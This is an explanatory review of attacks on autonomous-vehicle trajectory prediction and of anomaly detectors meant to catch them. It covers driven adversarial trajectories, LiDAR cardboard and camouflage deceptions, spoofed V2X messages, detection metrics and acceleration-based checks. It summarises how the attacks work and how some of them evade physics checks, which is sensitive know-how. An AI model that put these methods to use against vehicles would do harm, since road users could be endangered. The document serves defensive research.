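# Detecting Anomalous Trajectories to Protect Autonomous-Vehicle Motion Prediction from Attack

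## How motion prediction works and how its inputs can be manipulated

Motion prediction, more often called trajectory prediction in the research literature, is the part of an automated driving system that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An autonomous vehicle needs these forecasts to plan its own path, because whether it should overtake, yield or brake depends on where others will be once the manoeuvre is under way. The forecasting models are usually neural networks, and their main input is a few seconds of observed positions for each road user. Security researchers have shown that someone who controls this input can make the forecasts badly wrong. One proposed defence is trajectory anomaly detection, which examines the observed motion and raises an alarm if it appears abnormal, ideally before the vehicle acts on the forecast.

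### From sensors to a planned path

The conventional design is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data several times a second. A detection model turns each frame into three-dimensional boxes, one per object, each with a position, size and heading. A tracker then links each object's boxes across frames to produce a history trajectory, which contains a road user's recent observed positions and often their speed, acceleration and heading. The predictor uses the history trajectories of the road users in view, sometimes together with a map, to predict their future positions. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and the control software turns the plan into steering and braking.

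Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, write the prediction step as

$$\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X), \qquad X = (X^{-H+1}, \ldots, X^{0}), \qquad \hat{Y} = (\hat{Y}^{1}, \ldots, \hat{Y}^{T}).$$

Here $X^t$ holds the states of all road users at time step $t$, where $t = 0$ is the present. The predictor $M_\theta$, with trained parameters $\theta$, receives $H$ past steps and forecasts $T$ future steps. Predictors return either one future per road user or several, each with a probability.

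*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses three driving datasets, in which the predictor receives two or three seconds of past motion and predicts the next three to six seconds. In one of them, nuScenes, the history is four positions half a second apart. Baidu's Apollo 6.0 driving software uses two seconds of history at ten positions per second. A detector that works on history trajectories has the same few points to analyze.

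Two measures of prediction error recur throughout the field. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all future steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{t}-y^{t}\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^{T}-y^{T}\rVert.$$

If a forecast is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps, ADE is 2 metres and FDE is 3 metres.

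Neither measure accounts for direction, but an attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left gains nothing from an error to the right. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four measures: the average error to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards. Direction also affects whether an error is dangerous. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that wrongly predicting that a parked car will move off is harmless unless the predicted path crosses the autonomous vehicle's path.

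Some vehicles replace this chain of separate modules with an end-to-end system, which learns to drive directly from sensor data. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two designs. End-to-end systems still depend on a consistent picture of the surrounding traffic, but they may not produce a separate history trajectory that a detector could read. Ju and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues all attack modular systems.

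### Three routes to a wrong forecast

An adversarial trajectory is a history trajectory that an attacker has chosen or altered to cause prediction errors. In a driven attack, a real vehicle follows this trajectory, and the victim's sensors record it correctly. An attacker can also disturb the victim's sensors so that the detection model misplaces an object, or send false position reports by radio to vehicles that use them. Both methods produce a falsified track, which is a history trajectory that differs from the real motion.

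Whether a track is true matters more for detection than which equipment the attacker targeted. A falsified track conflicts with reality, so a second sensor or a simple physics check may expose it. If the attacker instead drives a real car along a path chosen to mislead the predictor, the track is accurate, and the only evidence of the attack is how the car moved.

### Driven attacks

Zhang and colleagues describe their study as the first of such attacks under real-world constraints. Their attacker controls one car close to the victim. They slightly shifted the positions in recorded trajectories, looking for the shift that made the forecast worst. Two limits kept the results drivable. No position could move by more than 1 metre, because the lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, which leaves a centred car 1 metre to spare on each side. Speed, acceleration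 and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) also had to stay within three standard deviations of their means in the dataset.

The second limit is stricter for some datasets than for others. It capped acceleration along the road at about 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM, a set of highway recordings, and at about 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes, which covers city driving. For Apolloscape, another urban dataset, the cap was 9.9 m/s², roughly the acceleration of free fall. A trajectory can stay within the limit on Apolloscape and still contain movements that few drivers would make. This matters because most of the study's closer analysis uses Apolloscape.

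The team tested three predictors (GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++) on 100 scenarios from each dataset. The attacks raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, ADE rose from 1.97 to 7.14 metres. The team treats an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane width, as likely to change a vehicle's driving decision, and 62.2% of attacks exceeded it. That count appears to include errors both along and across the road, so not all of these cases would resemble a lane change.

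These headline figures are for a single forecast. A predictor issues a new forecast at every time step, so one bad forecast may do little harm before the next replaces it. The attack on Apolloscape was weaker when it had to hold for three seconds. It raised ADE by 142% instead of 239%, and the share of deviations beyond half a lane fell from 53.6% to 22%. Under a much tighter limit of 0.2 metres on how far positions could shift, the attack still raised ADE by 86%.

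An attack that used only the predictor's outputs did about as well as one with full access to the model, and about 90% of the trajectories built against one predictor also raised the error of another. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents a more recent attack that needs neither the model's internals nor its gradients. Map data gave some protection. Under attack, Trajectron++ had a 31% lower ADE with a map than without one, presumably because the attacker's driving cannot change the map.

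In one case study, the attacker's car drives straight ahead in the lane beside the victim, never more than half a metre from its original path. Over three seconds, the forecast's average leftward error grows from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path now crosses the victim's path, as it would in a lane change. Zhang and colleagues worked out from Apollo's open-source planning logic that the victim would try to stop short of the crossing point, decelerating at 12 m/s². This was calculated from recorded data, and no car actually braked. Ordinary road tyres can rarely deliver that much deceleration, so the figure is best read as a command to brake as hard as possible, which risks a collision with any vehicle behind.

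An attack can also delay the prediction of a real manoeuvre. In a second case, the attacker's car moved into the victim's lane, and the forecast showed the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have. The trajectory was smooth for most of its length, and the team's defences, smoothing and retraining, did not help. Most of the team's other adversarial trajectories were less smooth and changed acceleration often. This gave the team the idea for two simple detectors, though a small fraction of normal trajectories has the same pattern. Later attackers have tried harder to make the motion look normal.

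The team also reproduced a false lane change against Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator, where the simulated vehicle braked. Although this result comes from simulation, it is stronger evidence than a prediction error on a dataset, because the wrong forecast had to pass through a working planner to have any effect.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could drive such a trajectory on a real road. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the attacker's car. Lou and colleagues reply that a real car cannot easily follow a precomputed path so exactly, and that the plan assumes the victim travels at a particular speed. Yu, Han and colleagues agree with Lou in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* and add that normal motion elsewhere in the input window dilutes the effect over time. The simulator result does not settle the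 disagreement, because a simulated car follows its path perfectly.

### Corrupting the track through the sensors

Lou and colleagues avoid the driving problem by leaving the adversarial car parked. Ordinary objects near it, such as pieces of cardboard, add points to the victim's LiDAR data. The detection model then puts the car's bounding box slightly out of position or gives it the wrong heading. The tracker passes this error to the predictor, which forecasts that the parked car will pull out.

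Much of the effect comes from the weight predictors give to the newest observation. In one test with the predictor AgentFormer, the team disturbed one of five past states at a time and measured the average distance between the forecast path and the victim's planned path. Disturbing the oldest state reduced this distance from 6.3 to 5.9 metres, while disturbing the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres.

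On 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of up to 63%. This rate counts cases in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the victim's planned path, not actual collisions. The planner's response is more informative. In a run with less search effort, the attack turned more than half of the victim's planned paths into a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change.

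In this study, the team also drove a LiDAR-equipped test vehicle past a parked Tesla at about 5 or 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, where success meant moving the victim's planned path by more than 1 metre on average. Cardboard in random positions succeeded in none of ten runs. The team recorded the sensor data during the runs and fed it to the driving software afterwards, so the emergency braking occurred only in the software's plan. The speeds were also far below those of normal traffic, and the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's models. In dataset tests on a predictor other than the one used to plan the attack, the collision rate was at most 31%.

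An attack of this kind works at one point on the road and fades once the victim has passed it. In 2025 Yu and colleagues extended it to several successive frames. On 50 nuScenes scenes, they report a collision rate of 64%, against 42% for the method of Lou and colleagues. Averaged over four successive time steps, the gap was wider, at 53% against 26%. They tested only on the dataset, not on a real car. The advantage also disappeared, at 26% against 28%, when they tested both attacks on a predictor that neither had been built for. Collision rates are hard to compare across papers, which differ in their scenes and in how long the attacker may search. The older method, for example, scores 63% in one study and 42% in the other.

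An input detector examines the history trajectory, which can be irregular even when the forecast is smooth. This weakens the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that filters may struggle to catch their attack because the forecast paths look smooth.

Cameras can be manipulated in a similar way. Ju and colleagues designed a fixed camouflage pattern for a car's bodywork that looks different from different angles as the victim passes. By the third frame, the car's detected position had drifted by about half a metre on average, enough for the predictor to forecast a cut-in. In their main tests on nuScenes, two different sets of tracking, prediction and planning software braked hard (at 3 m/s² or more) in 55% and 62% of cases. The team chose scenes with favourable viewing angles and had full access to the detection model. A pattern optimised for one detection model shifted the detected position by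 no more than 0.13 metres on another, so this attack transfers between systems much less well than attacks carried out by driving a car along a chosen path.

### False reports by radio

Some vehicles receive position data from other vehicles and roadside equipment through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. In Europe, a Cooperative Awareness Message gives the sender's own position, speed and heading; the North American equivalent is the Basic Safety Message. A Collective Perception Message lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, so the receiver can account for a pedestrian or car that its own sensors cannot detect.

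*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cryptographic signature can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but an authorised sender can still send false data. In one of the paper's two examples, a leading vehicle sends a false speed or position and the follower does not slow in time. In the other, a vehicle approaching a junction sends false data and the receiver underestimates the risk of a side-on crash.

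Some false reports are cruder than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists several types from VeReMi, a widely used public dataset of simulated attacks. A sender may repeat one fixed position, add a constant offset to its true position, send a new random position each time, or send correct values late. Random positions produce a track that no vehicle could drive. A constant offset shifts the real track sideways or along the road without changing its shape, so the result may look ordinary on its own.

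Gaber and colleagues built a traffic simulation with 76 kinds of message attack and 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of them attackers. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully reported its changed movement, and that report affected a third vehicle. Harm can therefore reach cars that never received a false report. The simulation is limited evidence about motion prediction because the receiving software had no learned predictor, only a car-following function and two collision-warning functions, and because the simulator's safe-speed check was off while these functions were in control.

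Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, exposed commercial V2X units on a test bench to counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that imitated a vehicle moving at a steady 90, 145 or 200 km/h. They report that the attack degraded the service and went undetected. In this case the sender is honest but has the wrong position, so excluding dishonest senders would not help.

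All of these results come from researchers who attacked datasets, simulators, bench equipment or their own test car. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible and measure its effect, but they cannot be used to estimate the base rate, which is the share of trajectories encountered in operation that are adversarial.

### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each history trajectory an anomaly score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designer chooses the threshold. A lower one catches more attacks and also flags more innocent drivers. Suppose that a test set holds 100 adversarial and 900 benign trajectories, and that at some threshold an invented detector produces these counts:

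| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of adversarial trajectories that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign trajectories that raise an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from adversarial trajectories, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

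Precision depends on the mix of the test set as well as on the detector. If the test set had 10 adversarial trajectories instead of 100, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would raise 8 true alarms and 45 false ones, and its precision would drop to 15%. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 90% of the original test set correctly, compared with 93.5% for this one.

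All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. To compare detectors across thresholds, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under this curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For example, if three adversarial trajectories score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the adversarial trajectory scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.83. The ROC AUC is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

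The PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Its chance level equals the share of attacks in the test set, which is 0.10 for the counts in the table and would be 0.50 for an evenly split set. A PR AUC of 0.6 is therefore good for the first set but poor for the second. The ROC AUC does not depend on the share of attacks, but it averages over every threshold, including those that produce far too many false alarms for use on a road. Two detectors with the same ROC AUC can therefore catch very different numbers of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

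## What counts as an anomalous trajectory

Researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous trajectory. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that anomalies are hard to define formally because driving can depart from the normal in endless ways. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. At least four such concepts are in use for trajectories. A trajectory may count as anomalous because no vehicle could follow it, because drivers seldom follow it, because it conflicts with other evidence, or because the predictor handles it badly.

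Whether a trajectory is adversarial depends on the attacker's purpose, so it is a separate question from whether the trajectory is anomalous. A failed attack can produce a trajectory that is normal in all four senses.

### Four notions

In the conditions below, $x$ is the history trajectory that reaches the predictor, and $c$ is its context, meaning the map and the motion of nearby road users.

A trajectory is physically impossible if no vehicle could have produced it. Let $F$ be the set of paths that a vehicle can follow given its engine, brakes, steering and tyre grip, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest plausible measurement error. The condition is

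$$\min_{r \in F} \lVert x - r \rVert > \varepsilon.$$

The allowance for error is needed because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. At ten positions per second, a 10 cm error in one position changes the acceleration calculated from three successive positions by up to 20 m/s², about twice gravitational acceleration. Some recorded tracks fail even a generous test. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) discards any highway scene in which a vehicle jumps more than 10 metres between frames. At the paper's frame rate, that is 360 km/h, so the filter removes recording errors rather than fast drivers.

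Some published "physical" limits are statistical, so a trajectory outside them is unusual but may still be physically possible. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at three standard deviations from each dataset's mean, which may exclude firm braking that any car can perform if it is uncommon in the recordings.

A trajectory is statistically rare if it has low probability under normal driving in the same context. Adapted from the definition that Ruff and colleagues give, the condition is

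$$p^{+}(x \mid c) \le \tau,$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability density of normal trajectories and $\tau$ is a threshold. Context can decide the matter alone. A car going the wrong way down a one-way street may move in a straight line at an ordinary speed, and only the map makes its trajectory rare. The order of the movements also counts, because a sequence can be rare even if each value in it is common. The frequent changes of acceleration in the adversarial trajectories of Zhang and colleagues are an example.

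Using this definition requires choosing $\tau$ and a set of normal driving for comparison. If 1% of normal driving falls below $\tau$, the detector will flag that 1% even with perfect knowledge of $p^{+}$. In practice, the designer has to estimate the density from recordings. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that many classic methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. Examples are kernel density estimation, which scores an input by how many normal examples lie near it, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the normal data. Attackers break this assumption when they make small changes to real trajectories, because the altered trajectories cluster near normal driving.

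A trajectory is inconsistent if other evidence about the same vehicle contradicts it. Let $e$ be that evidence, such as a radar measurement or a radio report, and let $h(r)$ be what its source should have recorded if the vehicle had really followed path $r$. The trajectory is inconsistent if no path $r$ satisfies both

$$\lVert x - r \rVert \le \varepsilon_x \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert e - h(r) \rVert \le \varepsilon_e.$$

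Suppose a camera and a radar are each accurate to within 1 metre. If their measurements of a car's position are 3 metres apart, they contradict each other because no true position can explain both. Measurements 1.5 metres apart are consistent, since the car could be at the midpoint. Checking for this kind of contradiction requires a second source.

Finally, a trajectory is harmful to the predictor if it leads to a large error:

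$$E\big(M_\theta(x, c),\, y\big) > \delta.$$

Here $y$ is the path the road user actually takes next, $E$ is an error measure such as ADE, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable error. The condition depends on the predictor, so the same trajectory can be harmful to one model and harmless to another. It also depends on the road user's future path, so the vehicle cannot check it when making the forecast. A detector that has to raise an alarm in time must therefore rely on indirect signs.

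A wrong prediction also does not always endanger the vehicle. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) observe that predictors are often wrong in ordinary traffic. When a neighbouring car unexpectedly leaves its lane, for example, the error matters only if the car turns towards the autonomous vehicle's lane. They therefore count a failure only when the planner's actual cost falls among the worst few per cent of predicted costs.

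Lyu and colleagues measured how strongly prediction error correlates with danger. They built anomaly scores from the errors in nearly 29,000 highway scenes and compared them with five safety measures, including the smallest gap between vehicles and the time to collision. For the version of the score they chose, the rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. They consider this moderate agreement unsurprising because most of the safety measures compare only two vehicles at a time. The study also found 388 anomalies that time to collision and simple statistical methods had missed. Those scenes have no independent label, so it is hard to say how many were real hazards and how many were just difficult to predict.

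### Six cases

The table applies the four notions to six cases. Its entries follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

| Case | Physically impossible | Statistically rare | Inconsistent | Harmful to the predictor | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency swerve | No | Yes, unless the context includes the obstacle | No | Often | No |
| Drunk driver weaving | No | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
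| Tracker swaps two vehicles | Usually, unless the tracker smooths out the jump | Usually | Yes, if other evidence shows which vehicle is which | Often | No |
| Smooth driven attack | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes |
| Falsified but plausible track | No | No | Yes, if independent evidence exists | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes |
| Ordinary stop at a stop sign that the predictor fails to foresee | No | No | No | Yes | No |

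A few entries depend on what the detector can observe. A swerve is rare on an empty road, but most drivers would swerve if a child ran out in front of them. If the autonomous vehicle has not detected the child, its detector will flag a sensible reaction as anomalous. The tracker swap is an error in the vehicle's own software, and both cars may be driving normally. Each reported position belongs to a real car, but the tracker assigns it to the wrong one.

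None of the four notions means the same as "adversarial". The tracker swap is usually impossible and often inconsistent even though no attacker is involved, while the smooth driven attack is neither impossible nor inconsistent. Swerves and drunk driving are rare but are not attacks, and both kinds of attack in the table can look common. The unforeseen stop harms the predictor even though the driver is obeying the law, and an attack that fails causes no harm.

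No combination of these four notions can distinguish a driven attack that uses only common movements from the unforeseen stop, because both are possible, common, consistent and harmful.

The definition also implies that a driven attack cannot be inconsistent. Let $r$ be the path that the attacker's car drove. If the sensors work, the track is close to $r$ and the other evidence agrees with $r$, so $r$ satisfies both conditions. Adding sensors only confirms that the car moved as it appeared to. A faulty radar could create a contradiction, but it would do the same for an innocent car.

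A detector also cannot infer intent from positions alone. Suppose that two cars drift half a metre towards the lane line in identical traffic. Software is steering one of them to mislead the predictor, and the driver of the other is reaching for a phone. The detector receives the same $x$ and $c$ for both, so it must give them the same score. With enough examples, it might learn that attackers make this movement more often than other drivers do, but that difference between groups cannot show which of these two cars is the attacker's.

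### Attacks and distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It describes the data as a whole, whereas an attack involves particular trajectories. Snow causes a shift for a predictor trained in dry weather, even with no attacker. An attack can occur without a shift, on a familiar road in familiar weather, using a trajectory that resembles thousands in the training data.

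A shift and an attack also produce errors in different ways. Snow falls regardless of the predictor's weaknesses, and it tends to affect many forecasts at once. An attacker looks for the trajectory that the predictor handles worst, so the error may be large but confined to one car. If an attack raised the ADE of one trajectory in 1,000 by 5 metres, the overall average would rise by only 5 millimetres. Monitoring average error could therefore reveal a shift but miss an attack.

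Ruff and colleagues report that some researchers distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. An anomaly comes from a different process than the normal data, an outlier is a rare product of the same process, and a novelty appears because the process has changed. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. By analogy, an attack is an anomaly, an emergency swerve is an outlier and driving in a new city is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues add that the methods for detecting the three are essentially the same, since all involve finding regions of low probability. An alarm from such a method therefore does not indicate which of the three caused it.

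The right response also differs. For a new city, developers can collect recordings there and retrain the predictor. Retraining may also help after an attack, but the attacker can then search for weaknesses in the new model.

Classifications made for safety testing do not fill this gap. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) divides scenarios absent from the training data into anomalous ones, which carry a high risk of collision, and novel ones, which carry no added risk. A third category, risky scenarios, covers those that appear in the training data but can still lead to a collision. None of these categories depends on whether anyone is attacking.

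### How researchers label anomalies

Testing a detector requires a label for each trajectory, and the labelling rule determines what a good score means. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, use "anomalous" and "adversarial" interchangeably. They took two-second trajectories from Argoverse, a family of datasets recorded in US cities, and used an automated search to find alterations that caused large prediction errors. For attacks meant to cause sideways error, a trajectory counted as anomalous if it could cause more than 1.5 metres of lateral error. For attacks meant to cause error in any direction, the threshold was an average displacement error (ADE) of 5 metres.

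Under this rule, a trajectory is anomalous only if it harms the predictor and was produced by the attack search. A detector that does well on this label has been shown to separate successful attacks from recorded driving, but not to recognise harmful trajectories in general. For example, the rule excludes an innocent driver whose stop the predictor fails to foresee. The detector might also be responding to traces of the alteration itself. One way to test this is to add equally large alterations that barely change the forecast and see whether the detector flags those too.

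Benchmarks of abnormal driving rely on human judgement instead. For *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021) recorded people driving two cars on a simulated highway. They defined 11 kinds of anomaly as rule-breaking or careless driving, including tailgating and driving the wrong way, and recorded each three times. Experts then labelled every frame. The proposed detector flags trajectories of low probability, so the test compares a measure of rarity with a label for bad driving, and bad driving can be common. The detector learned what is normal from 80 simulated sequences without any tailgating, but tailgating may be common enough on a busy real motorway to pass as normal.

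*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same research group, places one human-controlled car among replayed traffic from Argoverse. It has 80 normal scenes and 80 abnormal ones, with 13 abnormal classes. The paper defines abnormal driving as rare, but annotators labelled the scenes by watching them from above, not by counting how often drivers behave that way. The labels also depend on the reason for a movement, so a swerve in reaction to another vehicle is classed differently from one caused by inattention.

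The annotators also marked 438 of the 7,545 time steps as neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, for instance during transitions, and the scoring excludes these steps. This is reasonable for comparing detectors fairly, but it removes some of the moments when an early alarm would be most useful. Good results on either benchmark are evidence that a detector can find certain kinds of bad driving, but not that it can find attacks, since none of the drivers was trying to mislead a predictor.

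Studies of distribution shift label inputs as anomalous when they are unlike the predictor's training data. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses one dataset whose test recordings include two cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and types of weather that are missing from the training set. The label applies to the whole scene, so a car driving straight at a steady speed in Tel Aviv counts as shifted. A second test removes left turns, right turns or fast trajectories from the Argoverse training data and treats the missing kind as unfamiliar. "Fast" means a top speed above the median, so about half of all ordinary driving receives the label. A detector that succeeds in these tests can recognise some inputs that its predictor was not trained for, which is valuable, but neither definition covers an attacker who stays within familiar driving.

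De Vita and colleagues also label by outcome. They compared 1,000 safe episodes in a driving simulator with 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the anomaly score one second before impact. This label is more closely related to danger than any of the others, but the simulated car's own driving policy caused the collisions, and no attacker was involved.

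## Detectors based on physical limits and consistency

Simple rules can detect tracks that are physically impossible or inconsistent, and they need little or no training on normal driving. The most basic detector calculates a vehicle's speed and acceleration from its positions and compares them with physical limits. Others compare the track with additional evidence, such as a second sensor, an earlier camera frame or a radio report.

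### From positions to accelerations

Suppose that a history trajectory gives positions $x^t$ at intervals of $\Delta$ seconds. The detector subtracts successive positions to get velocity, successive velocities to get acceleration, and successive accelerations to get jerk:

$$v^t = \frac{x^t - x^{t-1}}{\Delta}, \qquad a^t = \frac{v^t - v^{t-1}}{\Delta} = \frac{x^t - 2x^{t-1} + x^{t-2}}{\Delta^2}, \qquad j^t = \frac{a^t - a^{t-1}}{\Delta}.$$

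It then separates acceleration and jerk into parts along and across the direction of travel, and raises an alarm if any value exceeds its limit. Each subtraction leaves one fewer value, so six positions yield five velocities, four accelerations and three jerks, while the four positions of a nuScenes history yield only two accelerations and one jerk.

The formula for acceleration divides by $\Delta^2$, so the result depends heavily on the sampling rate. The table shows the acceleration, in m/s², that each of three disturbances adds when applied to the recorded positions of a car driving straight ahead at constant speed, whose true acceleration is zero. The first disturbance makes the positions alternate between 0.2 metres ahead of the true position and 0.2 metres behind it. The second is random measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, independent at each step. The third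 is a smooth sway of 0.2 metres either way that takes three seconds to complete.

| Disturbance | 2 positions per second | 10 per second | 10 per second, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating by ±0.2 m | 3.2 | 80 | 27 |
| Random noise of 0.05 m (standard deviation) | 0.5 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Smooth sway of ±0.2 m over 3 s (peak) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the alternating positions, $x^t - 2x^{t-1} + x^{t-2}$ is 0.8 metres. Dividing by 0.25 s² gives an acceleration of 3.2 m/s², and dividing by 0.01 s² gives 80 m/s². For the noise, the same expression has a variance of $(1 + 4 + 1)\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{6} \times 0.05$, or about 0.12 metres.

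At ten positions per second, the alternation is far beyond what any car can do, but noise would also push about half of this innocent car's calculated accelerations over a limit of 8 m/s², which is roughly hard braking on a dry road. At two positions per second, the noise hardly matters, but the alternation looks like firm braking and acceleration, which a real car can manage.

The usual remedy for noise is a filter. The last column shows the results when each position is replaced with the mean of three successive positions, the filter Zhang and colleagues use for smoothing. This filter cuts the noise to 3.3 m/s², so only about 1.6% of the calculated accelerations would exceed 8 m/s². It also removes two thirds of the alternation, but the rest is still easy to detect.

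A faster sampling rate or a filter does not help detect the sway, because its acceleration never exceeds 0.9 m/s². Slower manipulation is even harder to detect this way. A constant offset does not change velocity or acceleration, and a steady sideways drift does not change acceleration once it has started. A camouflage pattern that shifts a car's detected position by half a metre over several frames could therefore pass an acceleration check if the shift were gradual enough.

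A more elaborate version of the check uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from a model of vehicle motion and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A large gap between the prediction and the measurement suggests an anomaly. In a seminar abstract from the University of Waterloo, Shuhao Bian proposes a detector of this type for nonlinear vehicle dynamics. Because an attacker can stay within physical limits, Bian adds a second detector that checks whether a trajectory makes sense given the road, the traffic signals and the surrounding vehicles. Bian claims that the combination is more accurate and raises fewer false alarms, but the abstract gives no figures.

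### Limits taken from recordings

A designer can set the limits from vehicle engineering or from recorded driving. Zhang and colleagues used recordings, and their three-standard-deviation rule gives these maximum values, rounded here:

| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along / across (m/s²) | Jerk along / across (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 / 1.9 | 16.8 / 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
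| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 / 0.9 | 3.9 / 1.1 |

Apolloscape and nuScenes both cover city driving at two positions per second, yet Apolloscape's limit on acceleration along the road is almost four times as high. Some of this gap may come from how people drive, but a limit close to the acceleration of free fall suggests measurement error as well. If true accelerations have standard deviation $s$ and positions have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the calculated accelerations have a standard deviation of

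$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{6\sigma^2}{\Delta^4}}.$$

Noise in the recordings therefore raises the limit. Position errors of about 0.33 metres would be enough to raise it from the nuScenes figure to the Apolloscape one. These errors would have to lie mostly along the direction of travel, since Apolloscape's sideways limit is only 1.9 m/s². Timing errors would have this effect. If a timestamp is off by 30 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s appears 0.3 metres out of place along the road but not across it. This explanation is an inference from the limits. Zhang and colleagues checked the limits by hand and judged them physically reasonable.

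Looser limits let more attacks pass. At two positions per second, the alternating pattern from the first table has a jerk of 12.8 m/s³ along the road, which is within the Apolloscape limit of 16.8 for that direction but over the nuScenes limit of 3.9. The smooth sway passes on all three datasets if it runs along the road. If it runs sideways, it passes on Apolloscape but breaks the jerk limit for nuScenes and both the acceleration and jerk limits for NGSIM.

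Tight limits can flag normal driving because they depend on where the recordings were made. NGSIM covers highways, where cars seldom turn sharply. A car taking a bend of 300-metre radius at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has a sideways acceleration of 0.75 m/s², so a detector with the NGSIM limit would flag it.

Checking more values also produces more false alarms. If each quantity followed a normal distribution, about 0.3% of benign values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A trajectory of six positions has 19 values to check (five speeds, eight acceleration components and six jerk components), so up to 5% of benign trajectories could have at least one value out of bounds.

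### Two detectors for unsteady acceleration

Checking these limits would catch none of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues generated, because their search kept every adversarial trajectory within them. They instead looked for frequent changes of acceleration, which most of those trajectories had.

Their first detector calculates the variance of acceleration over the trajectory and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. For $n$ accelerations with mean $\bar a$, the variance is

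$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(a^t - \bar a)^2.$$

A car that brakes steadily at 3.2 m/s² has an acceleration variance of zero. A car that alternates between accelerating and braking at 3.2 m/s² has a variance of 10.2 m²/s⁴, although its largest acceleration has the same magnitude. The rule therefore measures how unsteady the acceleration is, and hard but steady braking does not trigger it.

The second detector is a support vector machine, a model that learns to separate two labelled groups. It treats each trajectory as a point whose coordinates are features, here the magnitude and direction of acceleration, and finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. The team used a radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity by distance and so allows a curved boundary. Unlike the one-class version, this model must be trained on examples of both groups.

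Zhang and colleagues made abnormal trajectories by adding random perturbations to normal ones that they had not used in the attack experiments. They fitted the support vector machine and chose the thresholds using both the normal and the abnormal trajectories, so neither detector was fitted to the optimised attacks they tested it on.

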